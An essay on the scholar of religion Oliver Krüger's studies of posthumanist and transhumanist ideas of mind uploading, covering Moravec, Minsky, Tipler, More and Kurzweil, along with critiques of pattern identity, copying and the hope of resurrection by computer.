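# Oliver Krüger on mind uploading and the religious promise of immortality

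## Krüger's books and the question they ask

Oliver Krüger is a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. Since about 2000 he has studied a small group of scientists and engineers who expect people to escape death by moving into computers. He asks where they got this expectation and what they took from older philosophy and from Christian hopes of salvation.

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technique in which a machine would record a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working model of it. Advocates expect the person to live on as that model, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call a whole brain emulation. In *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* ("Virtuality and Immortality"), Krüger (2019) points out that admirers and critics alike keep returning to one description, which the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1988. In Moravec's description,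 a robot surgeon scans the patient's brain layer by layer and writes a program that reproduces each layer's behavior. At the end, the abandoned body dies and the patient wakes up in the computer. Whether the one who wakes is the patient depends on the pattern theory of identity, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern does.

### From a Bonn thesis to *Virtual Immortality*

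Krüger studied sociology, archaeology and religious studies at Bonn from 1994 to 1999, according to Fribourg University's staff page *Oliver Krüger*, and then wrote his doctoral thesis on virtuality and immortality. The thesis was published as a book in 2004 and won the dissertation prize of the German association for his discipline. He then studied the Wicca movement's use of the internet at Heidelberg and American funeral culture at Princeton, and in 2007 he took the chair for the study of religion at Fribourg. The Heidelberg and Princeton projects continued the thesis's two subjects, media and death. Krüger's own list, *Publikationen & Vorträge*, includes several essays that combine these subjects again, on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later.

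He presented the argument in English in *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (2005), writing as Oliver Krueger. The paper rejects the idea, common among European media theorists at the time, that uploading revives Gnosis, the ancient teachings in which a divine spark must escape an evil material world.

Krüger recalls that nobody he talked to at a transhumanist congress in London in 2000 had heard of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he wondered whether Kurzweil belonged in his study. When several of the movement's networks dissolved some years later, he suspected that the whole thing had been a fashion of the turn of the millennium. He expressed that suspicion in the title of a 2011 essay, "Much Ado about Nothing". He credits Kurzweil with reviving the debate, first through *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and then through the Singularity University, a venue for workshops and marketing that grants no degrees.

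Krüger rewrote the book in 2017 and 2018. He shortened the part on media, dropped the material on androids, and reworked the history of ideas to include superintelligence and the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours and the future becomes unforeseeable. He had found few new actors and essentially no new ideas, but the emphasis had shifted. The subtitle changed from "The Visions of Posthumanism" in 2004 to "God, Evolution and the Singularity in Post- and Transhumanism" in 2019.

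Ali Jones and Paul Knight translated the new edition of Krüger's *Virtual Immortality*, which has been available in English since 2021. That year, Krüger also published the part on the singularity as an article, *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (Krüger, 2021). In a list that runs to 2023, Krüger announces further essays on the theme, including one on the "secular and religious entanglements of posthuman utopia".

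### Two movements under one name

Krüger has objected since at least 2005 to the common habit of calling everyone in this field a transhumanist. He distinguishes transhumanism from what he calls technological posthumanism by their origins, their followers' goals, and who is supposed to carry evolution forward.

According to Krüger, transhumanism began in California in the 1960s. Its early figures were the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, the psychedelic campaigner Timothy Leary, and Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics. That milieu produced the Extropians around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s and the World Transhumanist Association of Bostrom, Sandberg and David Pearce in 1998. Technological posthumanism consists of a handful of authors, with no comparable milieu, who wrote from the mid-1980s that artificial descendants would replace humanity. They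 based their arguments on cybernetics, the science of control and communication that Norbert Wiener founded, which describes living things as information-processing systems. Krüger says they took no notice of the transhumanists until the early 2000s.

Four men make up the core:

- Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, supplied the picture of the human being as an information-processing machine.
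- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the replacement of humanity his main theme in *Mind Children* (1988), which Krüger treats as the founding book.
- Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, claims that physics proves the resurrection of the dead.
- Ray Kurzweil, a former student of Minsky's who joined Google in 2012, combined the others' ideas and made them popular.

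The posthumanists' aims differ from those of the transhumanists mostly in being more distant. Transhumanists focus on things a living person might try, such as diets, drugs for concentration, prostheses and signing up for cryonics. Many also want to improve human genes. Posthumanists hardly mention any of this, and biological improvement plays no part in their plans because they expect to leave biology behind. Kurzweil is harder to classify. He writes health guides and takes up to 90 vitamin pills a day in order to live until the singularity. Krüger still counts him as a posthumanist because his forecasts centre on technology rather than the human being.

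According to Krüger, the decisive difference between transhumanists and posthumanists is who carries development forward. For transhumanists, it is human beings and whatever they turn themselves into. For posthumanists, robots and artificial intelligences continue evolution, and human survival in some virtual habitat is what Krüger calls "a welcome side effect". Moravec opens *Mind Children* by predicting that cultural change will sweep humanity aside and that humanity's own "artificial progeny" will take its place. The two camps also use the word "posthuman" differently. Transhumanists mostly use it for a human so improved that the word "human" no longer fits, while Moravec's side uses it for a wholly artificial intelligence.

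Krüger's distinction between posthumanists and transhumanists fits these thinkers' books better than their lives. By his own account, Moravec gave the opening address at the first conference of More's Extropy Institute in 1994, Minsky declared his support for cryonics at the third in 1997, and Tipler for a time co-edited the World Transhumanist Association's journal. Both camps also discuss uploading, since Sandberg and Bostrom, who speak of whole brain emulation, were founders of the association. The publisher's blurb for *Virtual Immortality* even lists Bostrom among the "posthumanist thinkers". Krüger admitted in 2005 that "the edge is fuzzy". The question of who carries evolution holds up best, because a reader can ask it of a text without knowing which conferences its author attended.

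A third body of thought, critical posthumanism, shares almost nothing with technological posthumanism except the name. It grew out of literary theory, beginning with the "Manifesto for Cyborgs" that the historian of science Donna Haraway published in 1985. Writers such as Rosi Braidotti and Cary Wolfe attack the humanist idea of "Man", which they consider Eurocentric and male-centred, and the Enlightenment faith that reason keeps perfecting him. Krüger describes their project as a reform of language and scholarship that only marginally concerns real technology. He considers the two posthumanisms nearly opposite, because Moravec and Kurzweil want rational perfection to continue in better hardware, while Braidotti wants to give up that ideal. Krüger studies only the technological posthumanists.

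### Why immortality holds the system together

Krüger says that human immortality is a mere by-product of the future these authors describe, but he also says that everything in their system depends on it. Both can be true, because the first claim is about the story and the second is about the argument. In the story, the machines spread and improve whether or not any humans come along, but the people telling it and the people they hope to persuade are human.

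If the worth of a life lies in how much information it processes, then better processors ought to take over. Without uploading, that argument may be a reason to prefer the machines, but it gives human readers nothing in return for disappearing. Krüger writes that humanity sacrifices itself for its artificial descendants, and that so large a sacrifice calls for a still greater compensation, which is eternal life. Without that prospect, he says, a plea for the age of artificial intelligence and the end of humanity would sound absurd. He treats the other promises as peripheral, including the merging of all minds in one superintelligence and the rescue of the cosmos from heat death, the final state in which no usable energy remains. Authors differ on how much those promises matter to them.

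The evidence is that all four authors Krüger studies include present-day humans in the futures they describe. Moravec and Tipler go furthest in accepting that the biological species will end, but Moravec still gives its members a kind of virtual reserve, and Tipler has everyone who ever lived resurrected.

That shows the promise is always present, but not quite that the system needs it. Krüger sometimes makes this stronger claim, calling a human-made philosophy of human extinction without immortality simply unthinkable. But there is another possible consolation in Moravec's preface, where he hopes that we can take pride in the machines when they call themselves our descendants. Parents can feel that sort of pride while knowing that they will die. Many readers might not settle for this, and Krüger's milder claim, that the plea would sound absurd, seems right about most of them.

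Krüger also explains why the promise of immortality is so central to posthumanism. He finds a wish for control in all the posthumanists, from Minsky's theory of thinking to their hopes of abolishing illness, ageing and unwanted pregnancy, and death is the largest thing people cannot control. People can manage their bodies only so far, and the weather and the climate hardly at all, whereas every event inside a computer follows from a rule. The posthumanists therefore propose to exchange the uncontrollable world for a computed one, while earlier enthusiasts for technology offered remedies for particular problems.

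### A history of ideas and its limits

In his books, Krüger asks how people around the year 2000 came to argue for replacing their own species, and why they did so in the United States. He observes that parts of Europe and Japan were just as advanced but the movement did not start there, so computers alone can't explain it. He thinks experience with media is part of the explanation. The philosopher Günther Anders had described a "Promethean shame", the inferiority people feel before their own flawless products, and Krüger extends it to images on a screen, which do not age or die as their originals do. But he denies that such experiences determine what people think. People interpret them using ideas already present in their culture, and he sets out to trace those ideas.

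Krüger divides the work between two questions that posthumanists themselves have to answer: how anyone could produce a perfect simulation of a person, and how we get from here to the promised future. He addresses the first through the history of the idea that humans are machines and the second through theories of progress.

Krüger's method is reception history, which he takes from the literary scholar Hans Robert Jauss and the Constance School. On this view a text has no fixed meaning. Later readers interpret it in their own situation, to answer questions its author may never have asked. Michael Stausberg had brought the approach into the study of religion with a work on Europe's fascination with Zarathustra. For Krüger, it means that when a roboticist garbles Descartes, the historian asks what the roboticist selected and what he used it for, rather than correcting the mistake.

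The word "transhuman" is a good example of what this yields. Dante coined the Italian verb *trasumanar* for his ascent into paradise, alluding to Ovid's fisherman who becomes a sea god and to the apostle Paul's vision of heaven. Henry Francis Cary's 1814 English translation turned the verb into the adjective "transhuman". In 1940 the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall wrote of "Paul's Transhumanism". In 1951 the biologist Julian Huxley, who is not known to have read Lighthall, used "transhumanism" as the name for his own programme of humanity overcoming its limits.

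Transhumanists have told the story differently. As late as 2000 they credited the word "transhuman" to Esfandiary. In 2004 and 2005, the sociologist James Hughes and Bostrom traced the movement's history much further back, giving prominence to Huxley and other British scientists. Hughes left out the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and Bostrom remarked that Teilhard's ideas had not caught on, although Tipler had built an entire cosmology on them. Krüger calls this an invented tradition, a term he borrows from the historian Eric Hobsbawm, and tentatively infers that religious predecessors were a hindrance to a movement that wanted to look scientific.

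He applies the same approach to religion in general. He asks what these movements' authors do with religious ideas, not whether the movements are religions.

Krüger says he offers no philosophical verdict on transhumanism, posthumanism, or any computer technology or biotechnology, though he hopes that philosophers will find his history useful. In his 2021 article he also sets aside whether the singularity is technically feasible. He doesn't always keep to these limits. In the 2019 book he calls the posthumanist claim to an inevitable cosmic destiny totalitarian, and the virtual paradise a banal dream of ageing men. He also rules on feasibility there, arguing that an exact emulation of a person will never be possible because it would have to determine events inside the atom, which quantum mechanics forbids. This is a weak argument against Moravec, because the surgeon he describes doesn't need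 to copy every particle exactly, only to write a program that behaves as a layer of brain tissue does.

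## How Minsky and Moravec turn the person into information

A robot surgeon can move a patient into a computer only if the patient is the kind of thing a program can reproduce. Minsky and Moravec believed this, and their reasons, as Krüger reconstructs them, form a chain:

1. A human being is a machine, because everything in the body follows physical laws.
2. The mind is what the brain does.
3. What the brain does is process information.
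4. The same processing can run on other matter, such as computer chips.
5. So the death of the body need not end the person.

Krüger stresses the first step. If people had a soul, or anything else beyond their molecules and how they are arranged, a simulation would leave it out. But many people accept the first two steps without expecting to survive in a computer. That expectation comes mostly from the third step, which Krüger traces to the engineers and mathematicians of the 1940s.

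### The human being as a message

In a 1943 paper, Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a method of describing animals and machines in the same terms, as systems that steer towards a goal. A later defence of the paper states that "as objects of scientific inquiry, humans do not differ from machines", which leaves open whether they differ in other respects. Wiener also compared the nerve cell, which either fires or does not, with the vacuum tubes of early computers.

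Wiener went further in 1950. Since a living body keeps exchanging its material, he located its identity in its form and compared its individuality to that of a flame rather than a stone. People can transmit, alter or duplicate a form, so Wiener saw no absolute boundary, at least in theory, between sending a telegram and sending a human being. He briefly discussed the difficulty of scanning a body and rebuilding it elsewhere. His account already contained the pattern theory of identity, but it did not involve computers or eternal life.

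In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, addressed the narrower problem of sending signals reliably through a noisy channel. He measured the information in a message by the number of messages the sender could have chosen. Choosing one of *N* equally likely messages conveys log₂ *N* bits, so one message out of eight conveys three bits, whatever it means. Warren Weaver, who wrote a commentary for the book edition, compared the theory to a discreet postal clerk who accepts every telegram and pays no attention to its meaning. The British researcher Donald MacKay had proposed a rival measure based on what a message changed in its receiver. Engineers preferred Shannon's measure because its value doesn't depend on the context or the carrier.

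According to Krüger, posthumanists turn engineering into doctrine when they apply this definition to people. Shannon had left out meaning and the physical carrier for practical reasons, and he insisted that his theory concerned only telecommunications. The posthumanists made it into what Krüger calls an "ideology" that ties personal identity to a disembodied pattern. He does not blame Wiener, who thought that anyone who valued a worker only as an instrument of production agreed with the slave trader. But he thinks Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann relied on a weak argument. They defended the difference between humans and machines by citing the nervous system's much greater complexity, and engineers could narrow that gap.

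The personal connection is solid, because Minsky had studied with Wiener, Shannon and von Neumann before he taught Kurzweil and influenced Moravec. But Shannon's theory contributed less than Krüger suggests. It measures how far a message narrows the range of possible messages, and cannot settle whether two patterns are the same person. In *Dualism through Reductionism*, Moravec writes that the sentence "I am not jelly" is a single message however many books contain it, and that there is a second message only if someone changes it significantly. He identifies a message by the information it conveys, whatever the encoding. Shannon could not have used this definition, because it depends on meaning, which he had set aside. Wiener's telegram is the closer precedent. Krüger's main charge still stands, because the technical theory does not support the doctrine.

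### Minsky's ship

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky explains intelligence as the joint work of many simple processes and objects to the idea of an inborn soul because it couldn't learn. He argues that a soul incapable of change would be useless to a mind, and that existing as one would be no better than death. He finds the value of a self "not in some small, precious core, but in its vast constructed crust". Krüger replies that Minsky considers a single religious idea of the soul and asks only what it would do for an information-processing system, which settles the answer in advance. Other Christian ideas of the soul would have been harder to dismiss this way, such as the eighteenth-century physician David Hartley's view that a soul advances by stages.

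If the self is something built, it may be possible to build it again out of other parts. Minsky compares the brain to a ship. A ship still does what it did before after every plank has been replaced, and the same should hold for a brain whose cells are replaced by computer chips. The example goes back to Plutarch's story of the ship of Theseus, which Thomas Hobbes discussed in the seventeenth century. Krüger notes that Hobbes came to a different conclusion. For Hobbes, a person or a state remains the same as long as its form of life continues, but a ship with none of its old material is numerically another ship. He would therefore have agreed that people can remain the same while their matter changes, but he would not have accepted the ship as the reason. Minsky's example also doesn't show that the rebuilt brain would be the same one, because two things can do the same job and still be distinct,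 like two ferries on the same route.

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) says that a brain transplant would not save anybody, because the patient would lose the knowledge and processes that make up his identity. Gradual replacement could avoid this loss, since new parts could learn from the old ones. He expects people to eventually replace every part of the body and brain, and adds, "Needless to say, in doing so, we'll be making ourselves into machines."

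This is an odd thing for Minsky to say, since he had been telling his readers for years that they were already machines. Following Günther Anders and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, Krüger concludes that posthumanists mechanise people twice, first by definition and then by surgery. Defining people as machines lets posthumanists compare them with computers and judge them slow, and it makes the surgery look like maintenance. But the two steps use different meanings of "machine". A kidney is a machine in the sense that it obeys physical laws, while a dialysis machine is also something that people designed and can repair. Being machines in the first sense doesn't guarantee that anyone can turn us into the second kind.

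### Moravec's surgeon and the problem of copies

In *After Life*, an essay adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) describes in detail the layer-by-layer operation, performed on a patient who is awake. For each layer, the surgeon records the tissue's chemistry and the pulses between its neurons, then adjusts the program that models it until the program's signals almost perfectly match those of the tissue. While the patient presses a button, electrodes override the layer and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. If he notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the bypassed tissue and goes one layer deeper. The surgeon continues until the skull is empty, and the patient never loses his train of thought.

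The procedure is persuasive because it is so slow that the patient never seems to die. But Moravec doesn't think survival depends on the slowness. He also offers a scan "in one fell swoop", and he calls it a misconception that this would produce only a copy. People who object hold what he calls body identity, the view that a person is a particular piece of matter. Moravec holds pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in head and body: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved."

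In *Robot* (1999) Moravec writes that the death of a body should no more destroy a soul than clearing an abacus destroys a number. This comparison doesn't fit his own theory. A number isn't an event that happens on the abacus, so clearing the beads can't end it. If a person is partly a process, a better comparison is a calculation in progress, which clearing the beads does end. Another abacus could resume the calculation if someone had recorded the positions of the beads, and a person's survival would likewise depend on a copy.

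Krüger reports that, for Moravec, several simultaneous copies of a person can all rightly claim to be the original. Moravec's essay limits this to the moment of copying, because the copies have different experiences as soon as they are active and in time become two people. He argues that destroying one of them right away kills nobody, but that doing so after a year is the murder of a unique human being. Between those points the loss is a matter of degree, and a recent backup saves most of the person. He admits that he can't say exactly when destroying a copy becomes murder.

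The computer scientist Adam Drozdek thinks the original person gains nothing from this. In *On cyberimmortality*, Drozdek (2015) points out that a harmless scan would leave the original standing in the scanning room, and that person would hardly accept being destroyed because a copy exists. Moravec considers such fears a leftover from the time when everyone had only one copy. But if the original has gone on living, Drozdek is right by Moravec's own rule, because the original and the copy have diverged and a unique person is about to die. If the scan destroys the brain at once, the two men still disagree over what "the same person" means. Asking the copy would not settle the question, because it would report having survived either way.

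Moravec expects uploaded people to merge memories with their own copies and then with strangers, until most of what they remember happened to somebody else. "Concepts of life, death, and identity will lose their present meaning", he writes, and he seems to welcome the change. But if a person is a pattern, this merging is one way a person could end, because the original pattern might not last.

### Descartes without the soul

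Moravec traces the comparison between humans and machines to René Descartes. In his *Treatise on Man*, written in 1633, Descartes imagined a machine of earth that God had built to resemble us. It could walk and eat, and Descartes explained even its memory and moods mechanically, by fine particles in the blood. He reserved reasoning and willing for an immaterial soul. In the *Meditations* he then doubted everything he could, including his own body, but found he could not doubt that he was thinking.

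According to Krüger, the posthumanists take something from both books but discard what connected them. They keep the idea of the body as a machine and extend it to thought, as Moravec supposes Descartes would have done if he had known computers. They also keep the thinking self, to which the body matters so little that another carrier can replace it. But Descartes could separate thinking from the body only because he assigned it to a different substance, the soul, which the posthumanists have dropped. He also regarded a living human being as a close union of soul and body, not as a thinker with a body attached. As Krüger says, the soul's dominance holds only within Descartes' proof of existence, whereas the posthumanists make this dominance the essence of a human being.

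Without the immaterial soul, their view is close to that of Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician who realized during a severe fever how closely mind and body depend on each other. In *L'Homme Machine* (1747) he called the soul an empty word and said that the brain does the thinking. Krüger has found no posthumanist who refers to La Mettrie. He suggests that such ideas reached American scientists through the monist movement, which the biologist Ernst Haeckel and the writer Paul Carus made popular around 1900. This is plausible, but he doesn't document that any of these scientists read monist writings. Posthumanists seem to have known even Descartes mostly second-hand. Kurzweil lists three of Descartes's works in a bibliography but, Krüger says, drew on an introduction and an encyclopedia entry.

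But La Mettrie's thinking brain would die with its owner. To get from his view to uploading, the posthumanists have to separate the mind from the body again, so Krüger finds that they are materialists about what people consist of but still hold a dualist view of what matters in them. Moravec openly accepts the dualism, naming it in his title and saying that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", since a mind that can move between machines has an identity apart from any of them. His dualism is much weaker than Descartes', because the pattern always needs some machine to run on.

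### Is the mind a computation?

The philosopher Colin McGinn attacked the third step when he reviewed books by Moravec and Kurzweil in January 1999. He agreed that minds compute, as when they do arithmetic, but denied that this makes computing the essence of mind. A body and a car can both take you from A to B, but that doesn't make a body a car. According to Tech Monitor, McGinn also complained that the books relied too much on the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if its conversation passes for a human's.

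Moravec replied within days in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999). He criticizes another argument that McGinn had endorsed, John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man produces intelligent conversation by following rules, without understanding a word. Moravec calculates that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work for each second of talk, and considers the argument absurd. He has a point about how poorly we can imagine such a room, but it doesn't answer McGinn's comparison with the car. Minsky replies more generally that all proofs that machines cannot feel or understand secretly assume "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". But McGinn assumes no such spark in his comparison, and argues only that the conclusion doesn't follow.

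Moravec's button can't settle the matter by experiment, because the surgeon has already adjusted the program until its signals match those of the tissue. The patient would therefore say that he noticed no difference even if his experience had changed. Defenders of uploading can reply, as the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995, that it would be very strange for someone's experience to fade while he went on sincerely describing it as vivid. This argument from implausibility is probably their best. In *Existence as Ascription* (1999), Moravec starts from the premise that suitable minds in computers can be conscious and doesn't try to prove it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Krüger quotes, firmly believes that the brain is a machine but leaves open whether it is a computer. He recalls that people earlier took it for a hydrodynamic machine and then for a telephone exchange. McGinn has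 found a real gap, though he hasn't shown that nobody can close it.

### How exact must a copy be?

Krüger's own objection is that quantum mechanics rules out an exact emulation. He cites Werner Heisenberg's 1927 uncertainty principle and says the posthumanists never openly admit the problem. His objection assumes that they want to record every molecule of a body.

Minsky had dealt with the quantum objection in 1994. He argued that a copyist "would not need to know every minute detail", because brains would not work if the details mattered that much. Each system in an organism has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens in its smaller parts, so it should be enough to reproduce the effects that each part has on the others. Earlier in his book, Krüger reports a similar remark by Minsky, that a perfect match is unnecessary because the body keeps changing anyway, but he does not return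 to it when he raises the objection.

Sandberg and Bostrom make the same assumption in their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), though Krüger cites them as if they wanted to capture every molecule. They list levels of detail from whole brain regions down to quantum states and ask which one an emulation would need. Most experts at their workshop guessed somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside the cells. Leaving out finer detail depends on what they call scale separation, the existence of a level below which detail affects behaviour only in aggregate. Nobody knows yet whether the brain has such a level, or where it lies.

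Krüger takes the demand for molecular copies from passages in Minsky and Kurzweil suggesting that one could simulate a brain without understanding it, by copying all of it. Someone who doesn't understand the brain has to copy more of it, because he can't tell what he may safely leave out. Even so, the objection proves too much. Random events inside atoms also make it impossible to predict what a living brain will do tomorrow, and nobody thinks that its owner becomes someone else overnight. An emulation that diverged from its original no more than this would be good enough for Moravec's purposes, since he expects copies to diverge anyway. Quantum physics is a greater problem for those who want to recompute people long dead. Krüger shows how Moravec and Tipler turn to the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible quantum outcome occurs in some universe, to keep the past calculable.

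As of 2026, brain emulation is still very far from a human being. In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model from it the same year. They gave all neurons the same simple electrical properties, and the model still correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and trigger feeding, which mildly supports Minsky's view of how much detail is needed. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Uploading would also require the memories of one individual, while Shiu's model shows how fly brains work in general.

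### A wish for total control

Krüger connects these authors' strong interest in a calculable universe to the wish for control that he finds in all of them. For Minsky, knowing a cause means knowing how to change one thing without affecting the rest, and nobody can control what he does not possess, so the body becomes the mind's property. Krüger also sees something American in this. Wiener had described upper-middle-class children who grow up as if every day were Christmas and, as adults, treat death as an accident and try to build a heaven on earth.

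Some of Moravec's details fit this reading well, such as his uploaded people keeping backups in many places and adjusting their own capacity for boredom. But he and Minsky give other reasons. Moravec can't bear the idea of "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explain their discoveries in baby talk. Minsky reports that his scientist friends could use many centuries because they had so many problems to solve. These reasons sound more like ambition and curiosity than a need for control. Moravec also looks forward to remembering mostly other people's lives, so he doesn't seem very attached to his own.

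Krüger calls the mastery of death an illusion, and it would remain one for uploaded minds. Every step in a computer may follow a rule, but that would not give the minds running on it control over anything. Drozdek imagines one uploaded mind that hates another and writes a virus to delete every copy of it. He adds that even without enemies, uploaded minds would depend on hardware that wears out and on someone to maintain the backups.

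## Resurrection and endless life in Tipler, More and Kurzweil

Frank Tipler's solution to hardware wearing out, set out in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), is to run human minds on the universe itself as it collapses. He also wants to bring back everyone who has ever died, and he considers this project both physics and theology. Max More sees no God at the end of history and thinks the people Tipler resurrected would not be the ones who had died. Ray Kurzweil argues from trends in computing, but Krüger finds that he has taken on the role of a prophet.

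### Tipler's soul as a program

Tipler argues that a human being can be in only a finite number of quantum states, and concludes that a person is "a finite state machine, and nothing but a finite state machine". He regards the soul as the program that this machine runs, and is willing to call the program's survival the immortality of the soul.

Tipler's theory of resurrection requires a universe that eventually stops expanding and collapses into a single point. He calls this final state the Omega Point, after Teilhard de Chardin, and identifies it with God. He expects life to have spread through the cosmos by then in the form of computers. Near the end, the speed of computation rises without limit, so an infinite amount of computing fits into the finite time that remains, and simulated people would experience it as endless life. A computer with that capacity wouldn't need records of the dead,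 because it could emulate "all logically possible variants of our world", which would include everyone who ever lived.

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which counts against the collapse that Tipler's cosmology requires. According to Krüger, Tipler still maintained in a 2013 interview that life must move into computers as the final state approaches, and he considers it mathematically proven that the universe is closed.

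Tipler's afterlife includes much traditional theology. The dead have no claim to resurrection and depend on the grace of the Omega Point. Krüger compares this to the Calvinist doctrine that God alone chooses whom to save. Tipler allows for a kind of purgatory, the resurrection of pets whose owners want them back, and an eventual union with God, but he excludes the incorrigibly evil. Krüger remarks that simulating every possible universe seems incompatible with a purely happy afterlife. He is right, since many possible universes are horrible and some contain the incorrigibly evil.

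Tipler also claims Thomas Aquinas as a predecessor. Aquinas thought that a human soul needs a body in order to think and feel, and Tipler compares this to a program that needs a computer. He points out that the word "information" comes from "form", the Aristotelian term for what the soul is to the body. He also takes up a puzzle that Aquinas discussed, about who gets the flesh back at the resurrection if a cannibal has eaten other people. Tipler answers that nobody needs the old flesh, because God can restore the pattern.

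Krüger corrects Tipler on Aquinas in a footnote. For Aquinas, a human being is the unity that the soul, as the life of the body, forms with matter. Only this unity is a person, so Aquinas's person cannot be reduced to a program. Part of Tipler's comparison still holds, because the risen dead in his account have bodies, though simulated ones. The more serious problem is that Tipler gives up the part of Aquinas he most needs. Aquinas held that the soul outlives the body, which helps explain why the person who rises is the one who died, but Tipler says that quantum mechanics makes this continuity unnecessary.

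### More's reply

More worked on this question in his doctoral thesis, *The Diachronic Self* (1995). He follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a person's survival consists in psychological links such as memories and intentions, with no deeper fact behind them. "I am nothing more than the connectedness and continuity of my psychological states", More writes. On the most permissive version of this view, it doesn't matter what carries the links, so a computer could carry them.

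More accepts the permissive version but requires the later person to be causally connected to the earlier one. A brain scan meets this condition because the program depends on how the brain was. Tipler's method doesn't, because his computer would produce every possible person, including somebody exactly like Napoleon even if Napoleon had never lived. More therefore denies that Tipler's resurrected people would be the ones who died.

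Tipler can reply that two systems in the same quantum state are identical and that no further question remains. He and More therefore disagree about whether exact likeness is enough or history also matters. If a machine typing at random happened to reproduce a letter from your mother, the result would still not be a letter from her, and that intuition favours More. The drawback of More's view is that no examination of the resurrected man, however thorough, could settle whether he is Napoleon. Moravec's idea of reconstructing the dead from archaeological finds and fragments of biography comes a little closer to meeting More's standard, since those traces come from the person.

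More defines death in the same terms. He compares a person who has just died to a broken-down car. Nobody can say when a car is finally dead, because somebody may still repair it. More considers a person finally dead only when the information about his structure is gone, and until then calls him "deanimated". Krüger concludes that this makes it impossible to establish that anyone is definitively dead. That goes a little too far, since a person whose brain has been cremated is clearly dead by this definition, but it is true of people with damaged brains, because nobody knows how much future technology could recover. The definition comes from cryonics, and More became head of the cryonics provider Alcor in 2011.

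He is more careful than Tipler in other ways. He warns against "a faulty dualism" and insists that a simulated person would need the functions of a body, though not any particular body. He prefers to speak of a life without a fixed limit, which a person could still choose to end. He also rejects Teilhard's Omega Point, because he does not believe that evolution has a final goal. In the theological dissertation *The Desire to Upload*, Villegas (2023) objects that digital immortality is a true endpoint of transhumanist thinking, whatever More may say. But Teilhard meant that history is heading for union with God, and More can want to go on living without believing that history has such a goal.

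### From long life to life in a computer

Krüger traces the idea of immortality by computer to the medical search for a longer life and to fiction about machines that could preserve a person.

In the sixteenth century the Italian Luigi Cornaro recommended a strict diet to prolong life, and in 1623 Francis Bacon collected every method he could find for doing so. Writers of this period took the great ages of the biblical patriarchs as evidence that people could live for centuries. Enlightenment writers went from hoping for longer lives to predicting them. The French philosopher Condorcet expected the human lifespan to keep growing, though he denied that anyone would become immortal. His English contemporary William Godwin asked in 1793, "why may not man one day be immortal?", and suggested that people should begin by overcoming sleep.

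These writers expected society to improve morally along with the body. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov went further and wanted humanity to resurrect all its ancestors, whose sacrifices had made progress possible. In a 1922 manifesto, his followers demanded immortality as a right for everyone. Krüger finds no direct link between them and the early American transhumanists, but he contrasts Fedorov's view of resurrection as a duty the living owed to the dead with the posthumanists' offer of immortality to individuals.

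The earliest example in fiction is an 1892 novel by Jules Verne, in which a baron combines a phonograph with a moving image so well that a dead singer's fiancé believes she is alive. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), citizens spend ages stored in a central computer and return from time to time in new bodies. In Stanisław Lem's *Dialogues* (1957), two philosophers conclude that even a perfect copy would not be a continuation of the person. *Star Trek* brought the idea of mind uploading to American television in 1966, with a scientist who moves his mind into an android and becomes a ruthless killer.

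The medical and fictional traditions came together in 1971. George Martin, a pathologist, proposed in a medical journal that future computers might read out the information in frozen brains. That same year an IBM employee, Dick Fredericksen, discussed moving a mind into a robot in his private newsletter, which the young Moravec found on a notice board at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Moravec first published his surgical procedure in 1979, in a science fiction magazine that also printed non-fiction. This history explains why he describes the end of the human body as an operation in a hospital. The posthumanists hardly mention the novelists, which is odd given this history. Krüger suspects they wanted to look serious, and points out that they also left out the novelists' warnings about who would control the machines.

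Cryonics is the only part of this history that people have put into practice. Robert Ettinger argued in 1964 that freezing stops decay and that future doctors will probably be able to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed the patient. Krüger attributes the appeal of cryonics to American funeral customs. Since the Civil War, undertakers had embalmed the dead and sold ever more durable coffins, so Americans already had a strong wish to keep the body whole. Cryonicists froze their first patient in the full sense, the psychologist James Bedford, in January 1967. By June 2018 the three main providers held fewer than 400 bodies and heads. Krüger thinks the lack of a funeral kept the number low, because relatives have no body to view and no grave to visit. He also finds a Christian pattern in cryonics, in which the dead wait and then rise in a better form, although in cryonics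 no God decides who will wake up and nobody has to deserve it.

### Kurzweil's year 2045

Kurzweil wants to stay alive long enough to avoid cryonic preservation. Villegas explains this reasoning using the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's term "longevity escape velocity", in which each medical advance gives a person enough extra years to benefit from the next one. For Kurzweil, the singularity makes the wait worthwhile.

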